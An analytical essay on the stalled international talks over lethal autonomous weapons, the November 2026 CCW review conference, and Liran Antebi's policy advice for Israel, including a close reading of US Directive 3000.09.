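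On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, and its chair presented it to the committee preparing the review conference, according to a UN transcript. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia had weakened the text before it was adopted. More than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

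Two proposals for a binding protocol followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft within a year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

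### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with an argument about procedure. The day before, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to the practice of letting observer organisations speak. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day.

At the mid-point, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That would probably have been enough if the CCW, which has 128 members, decided by majority. Because it decides by consensus, the supporters had to keep making concessions.

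Løvold, who writes in favour of a treaty, describes how the text was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate", the 2023 wording, as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. Around two on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

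Russia's role is the best documented. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations, and Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text during the week, but says the final refusals came from Russia. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, names Israel, the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules but quotes none of them. The final bargaining took place in private, so less is known about the American and Israeli arguments than about the result.

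Talks can now continue until 2028, but states do not have to adopt a binding treaty at the end, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. The 2021 mandate was to "elaborate" "possible measures" and the new one is to "elaborate" an instrument, which is modest progress for five years of work.

The outcome supports Antebi's forecast that the leading military powers would prevent a binding agreement. It provides little evidence for her argument about the CCW's narrow mandate, because the dispute was about whether to negotiate binding rules on weapons, not about AI in civilian life. Her dual-use argument also remains untested because there is no ban yet.

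Support for regulation is much broader than it was in 2018, although the 26 countries Antebi counted then and the 98 in November did not endorse the same thing, since a binding instrument could restrict some autonomous weapons without banning them all. The expert group's consensus in September also counts somewhat against her 2021 forecast, though the states agreed only on a weakened text and had left its legal nature open.

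Her estimate of "next to zero" was about an effective regime, and one failed conference cannot show whether it was right. States could still agree on a protocol by 2028, or avoid a Russian veto by pursuing a treaty outside the CCW. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s after the CCW had failed to agree on a full prohibition. Løvold reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in late October, so many might join such a treaty. It would still not bind countries that stayed out, as Antebi objects. The test of its effectiveness would be whether those countries also became less willing to buy, sell or use the weapons.

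## Israel's security needs and the policy Antebi recommends

A treaty might fail and still be worth supporting, so Antebi's doubts about enforcement do not settle what Israel should do. In her 2018 article, Antebi turns to Israel's interests and concludes that it has no incentive to support a preemptive ban, or any limit on its conduct in war beyond existing international law. She gives three reasons there, and her 2021 memorandum supplies a fourth:

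- Israel faces active threats and will want to keep the right to use autonomous systems in self-defence.
- Some of its adversaries are outside the CCW, so a new protocol could bind Israel without binding them.
- Israel makes and exports unmanned systems and loitering munitions, which a ban might cover.
- Israel has relied on advanced technology for its security for decades.

### Threats, exports and technology

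The threats to Israel are real, but they are reasons for a treaty as well as against one. Antebi reported in 2013 that a Hezbollah drone had entered Israeli airspace the previous October and that Hamas had tried to operate drones. If autonomous weapons become cheap and spread as she expects, Israel will have to defend itself against them, and limits that slowed its enemies would be useful. Her conclusion therefore depends on the claim that a treaty would not restrain those enemies.

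Gabi Siboni, who headed the INSS programme on military and strategic affairs, and the political analyst Yoni Eshpar also wrote about autonomous weapons for the institute, in *Dilemmas in the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2014). Like Antebi, they thought a sweeping ban excessive and unrealistic. But they argued that Israel has a clear interest in international mechanisms that would legitimise its own use of autonomous weapons and make it harder for others to develop, sell or use them without ethical limits. Antebi's 2018 article gives little weight to the benefit of restricting others.

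Antebi notes that Israel was the world's leading exporter of unmanned aircraft for part of the preceding decade. Citing foreign sources, she lists China, Germany, India, South Korea, Turkey, Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan as buyers of Israeli loitering munitions. She warns that the UN debate could lead to a ban on such weapons. But a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would affect the Harpy and Harop and might not affect most of the other Israeli models. Israel's commercial and security interests can also conflict, since an exported weapon may end up with an enemy.

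The fourth reason is often explained as Israel using technology to make up for having few soldiers. That argument does not appear in the 2018 article, though Antebi comes closer to it in the 2021 memorandum, where she describes a small country with limited resources that has long depended on technology. The advantage technology gives Israel has limits. Ben-Meir, a commentator quoted in The Jerusalem Post, observed that some of Israel's enemies were "going low-tech" and attacking with balloons and kites. He also implied that leaders who hesitate to send troops deep into Gaza, for fear of losing 500 to 1,000 of them, might do so if robots reduced the number of soldiers exposed. That would give Israel more freedom of action, but it is also what critics mean when they say that robots make war easier to start.

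### Iran, Lebanon and the CCW

Antebi wrote in 2018 that Lebanon and Iran, both in conflict with Israel, had not signed the CCW. That was true of Iran, but Lebanon appears to have joined in April 2017, more than a year before the article came out.

The mistake only slightly weakens the argument. Lebanon could still refuse a new protocol, and Israel's main opponent there is Hezbollah, an armed group that cannot join the convention.

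The CCW's own rules are a greater difficulty. Under Article 7, when a member fights a state that has not accepted a protocol, it must follow the protocol's restrictions toward that state only if that state accepts and applies them too. Such a protocol would not stop Israel from using autonomous weapons against Iran. Israel could still be at a disadvantage if the protocol also banned production, because Israel would then have no such weapons to use. The asymmetry Antebi fears is thus more likely to come from limits on making and selling the weapons than from limits on using them.

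### Allies, law and transparency

Antebi thinks Israel's international standing is too vulnerable for it to differ officially from most CCW members, so she advises against opposing a treaty openly and alone. She recommends joining forces with countries whose interests are similar because they are fighting abroad or buy Israeli systems, such as the United States, Britain, India and South Korea. She also advises Israel to watch what the United States and Russia do, because if they reject or leave the process, it will be easier for Israel to do the same.

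Siboni and Eshpar had also recommended cooperation, but with security and legal officials of other democracies, to agree on how to develop and use the weapons. Antebi's coalition is mainly a way to limit what a treaty can require. It worked in the short term at the November 2026 review conference, where Russia took most of the blame for the weakened text. But a country that wants to be known for using these weapons responsibly gains little from being grouped with Russia.

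Antebi also wants Israel to operate its systems strictly within international law, "as it has done until now", and to be transparent "as far as possible". She recommends transparency because it can help Israel obstruct those who want limits that do not suit it. This only works if outsiders believe what they are shown, and the dispute over Lavender suggests that general assurances are not enough. Her qualification also leaves the army to decide what to disclose, and details of how a person approves an attack are among the things it has most reason to keep secret.

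Finally, she recommends that Israel consider adopting official, public rules of its own, similar to those of the United States. These would set boundaries for the arms industry and give commanders "clear and unambiguous guidelines". Israel could cancel them if international events required it. Domestic rules might also fill a legal gap. The Jerusalem Post points to the duty to examine a new weapon's legality under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but Israel has not joined that protocol.

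### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012. In 2013 Antebi described it as a declaration that the department would not buy or use fully autonomous weapons in any attack mission and would always involve a human operator. She described it similarly in 2014 and 2018.

The text of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) contains no such promise. Like the 2023 version, it requires only room for appropriate human judgement, which a commander could exercise when deciding to launch a weapon. It allows three kinds of system to go through the ordinary approval process:

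1. Semi-autonomous weapons. If one of these is on an unmanned platform and loses communications, it must not attack targets that an authorised operator has not already selected.
2. Autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks under human supervision, as long as they do not select people as targets.
3. Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

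Two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve any other autonomous weapon, including one that selects and kills people, before formal development and again before the forces received it. Among other things, they had to make sure that lawyers had reviewed the weapon and that it could break off an attack or request human input if it could not finish in the intended time. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive these requirements, except the legal review.

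Antebi's mistake was common. The think tank CSIS notes in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the Defense Department's policy. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon also believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. Still, Siboni and Eshpar had quoted the directive's central sentence accurately in January 2014, three months before Antebi's chapter appeared.

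Antebi makes a second error in that chapter when she objects that the directive covers only "purchase and use" and so does not prevent development. The directive also applies to design, development and testing. She is right that it binds only the Department of Defense, so a company could develop a weapon with its own money for other customers. But foreign sales would still need government approval, which the directive mentions.

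The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), keeps the same approach and extends the exemption for supervised defensive weapons to those that protect drones and uncrewed vessels. A weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions or targets take it outside the original approval. The text also adds five principles for military AI, which must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

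The Pentagon may already have revised its policy again. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. The legal and policy site Just Security described the update as pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

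Read correctly, the American rules would restrict Israel's weapons and freedom of action less than Antebi's description implies if Israel copied them. Iron Dome would probably qualify for the defensive exemption even if it fired without an operator's approval. A Harop hunting radars on its own would probably need senior review, but the officials could approve it.

### From false solution to model

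Antebi's opinion of the Pentagon's directive changed between 2013 and 2018. In 2013 she asked whether the Pentagon really feared unnecessary deaths or wanted to silence the media and the public so that development could continue. In 2014 she was more critical, arguing that the directive bound no other country, did not cover civilian systems, and created "an appearance of restriction". She thought self-imposed limits might soothe public opinion for a while but would reduce the chance of a thorough international response. By 2018, however, she thought that adopting a similar measure would show Israel's "proper attitude" and understanding of the risks.

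She doesn't explain the change, although the 2018 article cites the 2014 chapter twice on other points. In 2014 she was asking what would protect humanity from autonomous technology in general, and one department's weapons policy was too narrow to do that. In 2018 she was asking instead what would serve Israel while the UN talks made little progress. If a treaty is unlikely anyway, it matters less if national rules distract from it.

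This explains some of the change, but not why she came to see revocable rules differently. In 2014 she complained, among other things, that American companies could have autonomous weapons ready in case the Pentagon cancelled the directive. In 2018 she counted the right to cancel among the advantages of national rules. Such rules had not become more reliable in the meantime, but now Israel would be the country free to cancel them.

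### Whether revocable rules can reassure anyone

One objection to national rules is that a government can drop them at will, so they reassure nobody. Antebi concedes that they are easier to cancel than international rules, but argues that they still have a better chance of improving how states use these weapons than a treaty that may never exist. She adds that they can guide commanders and industry in the meantime.

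This is a good answer as far as Israel's own forces are concerned. An officer must follow an order even if the government may change it next year, and a company that must include an abort function will design its product around that function. The American directive is also evidence that such rules can last. It has been in place since 2012 under presidents of both parties, and the 2023 revision kept its main requirement.

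It is a much weaker answer for foreign governments. Israel would be most tempted to cancel its rules during a major war, when other countries would most want it to keep them. Announcing in advance that it has the right to cancel them makes this worse. States can leave treaties too, but usually only after giving notice, whereas a defence ministry could suspend an internal rule in secret.

Israel could reduce this problem without accepting a treaty. It could promise to publish any change, or put the main requirements into law. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would do the second by writing a review process for autonomous weapons into the United States Code, though it would also establish a policy of "maximizing autonomy". By July a Senate panel had approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel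 Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A law is harder to cancel than a directive, which is presumably why Antebi, who wants Israel to stay flexible, did not suggest one for weapons in 2018.

The rules would also have to be clearer than the American ones. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revised directive missed an opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the original, including the meaning of "appropriate levels" of judgement. The directive sets out how officials should approve a weapon but gives much less guidance on how a commander should use it in a particular attack, so copying it would not produce the unambiguous guidance that Antebi promises.

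### The recommendations of 2021

The 2021 memorandum is more specific about what Israel's own rules should contain. In its final chapter, Antebi recommends that Israel:

- write a code of ethics for AI in the security establishment, especially for teams of people and machines
- determine which systems will keep mechanisms of human supervision and control
- create bodies to set safety standards for AI and supervise their use
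- develop principles of safety and responsibility that civilian organisations might also adopt
- review the standards and licences for exporting AI systems, to keep the industry strong while restricting sales that could harm Israel's security.

The list of supervised systems is the most useful of these for autonomous weapons because it would require the army to decide in advance where it will not rely on a machine, instead of leaving this to each unit. Antebi gives legal, moral and safety reasons for keeping supervision but does not name any weapon that should be on the list or say whether the public should see it.

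Antebi is more open to international limits than she was in 2018. She wants Israel to examine which applications of AI, if any, it should try to restrict through agreements, and which restrictions it should try to prevent. She also suggests that Israel join or lead efforts to keep AI out of the hands of "rogue elements". Siboni and Eshpar had described a similar two-sided interest seven years earlier.

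They had also anticipated other parts of her advice. In 2014 they proposed that the security establishment set guidelines for everyone who specifies weapons with autonomous capabilities, citing the American directive as a model, and that experts in law and ethics take part from the start. They also wanted the establishment to open some of its debates to the public, which they thought it could do without revealing technology secrets or operational plans. They favored openness because they wanted critics to take part in the discussion, whereas Antebi hoped in 2018 that transparency would help to obstruct critics.

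### Israeli policy and practice

Israel's diplomacy closely matches the 2018 advice. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Israel wrote that international humanitarian law applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons and provides a sufficient framework for their future use. It also wanted the discussion to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto, and warned against separate initiatives. In a 2025 paper to the UN on military AI in general, Israel noted that the term "artificial intelligence" can be interpreted in various ways.

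There is also some evidence of transparency. *Compliance by Design V*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, finds that Israeli companies and the army publish a relatively large amount, from technical descriptions to statements of doctrine. This is a low standard, because the comparison is with Russia, which publishes very little. The institute traces the difference to Israel's investment in defence research since the 1950s, long before Antebi recommended openness. Companies also have a commercial reason to describe what they sell.

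Human–machine teams, for which Antebi wanted a code of ethics, are already used in combat. Elta's Zvika Yarom told Ynet that the wars in Gaza and Ukraine had turned autonomy on the ground into "a real operational need". He said the company had worried about using autonomous tools beside soldiers but "saw that it works", and that its Panda robot had accumulated countless combat hours. Yarom was judging his own company's product, and his comments concern whether the machines work, which need not be settled in a code of ethics.

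The defence ministry created an administration for AI and autonomy in January 2025, a partial counterpart to the national AI body Antebi had called for. Israel also controls defence exports, but under a 2007 law that predates her recommendation. The proposals that would restrict the army most show the least progress. Israel does not appear to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09, a code of ethics for military AI, or a list of systems that must remain under human supervision. It may have classified versions, but these would not provide the public evidence of responsibility that Antebi wanted in 2018.

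Even where Israel's policy matches Antebi's advice, it is hard to say who influenced whom. The expert committee that advised her on the memorandum included the chief data officer of the army's telecommunications branch, the head of AI at the defence administration that develops weapons, and officials from the prime minister's office and the intelligence ministry. These institutions may already have held some of the ideas she recommended.
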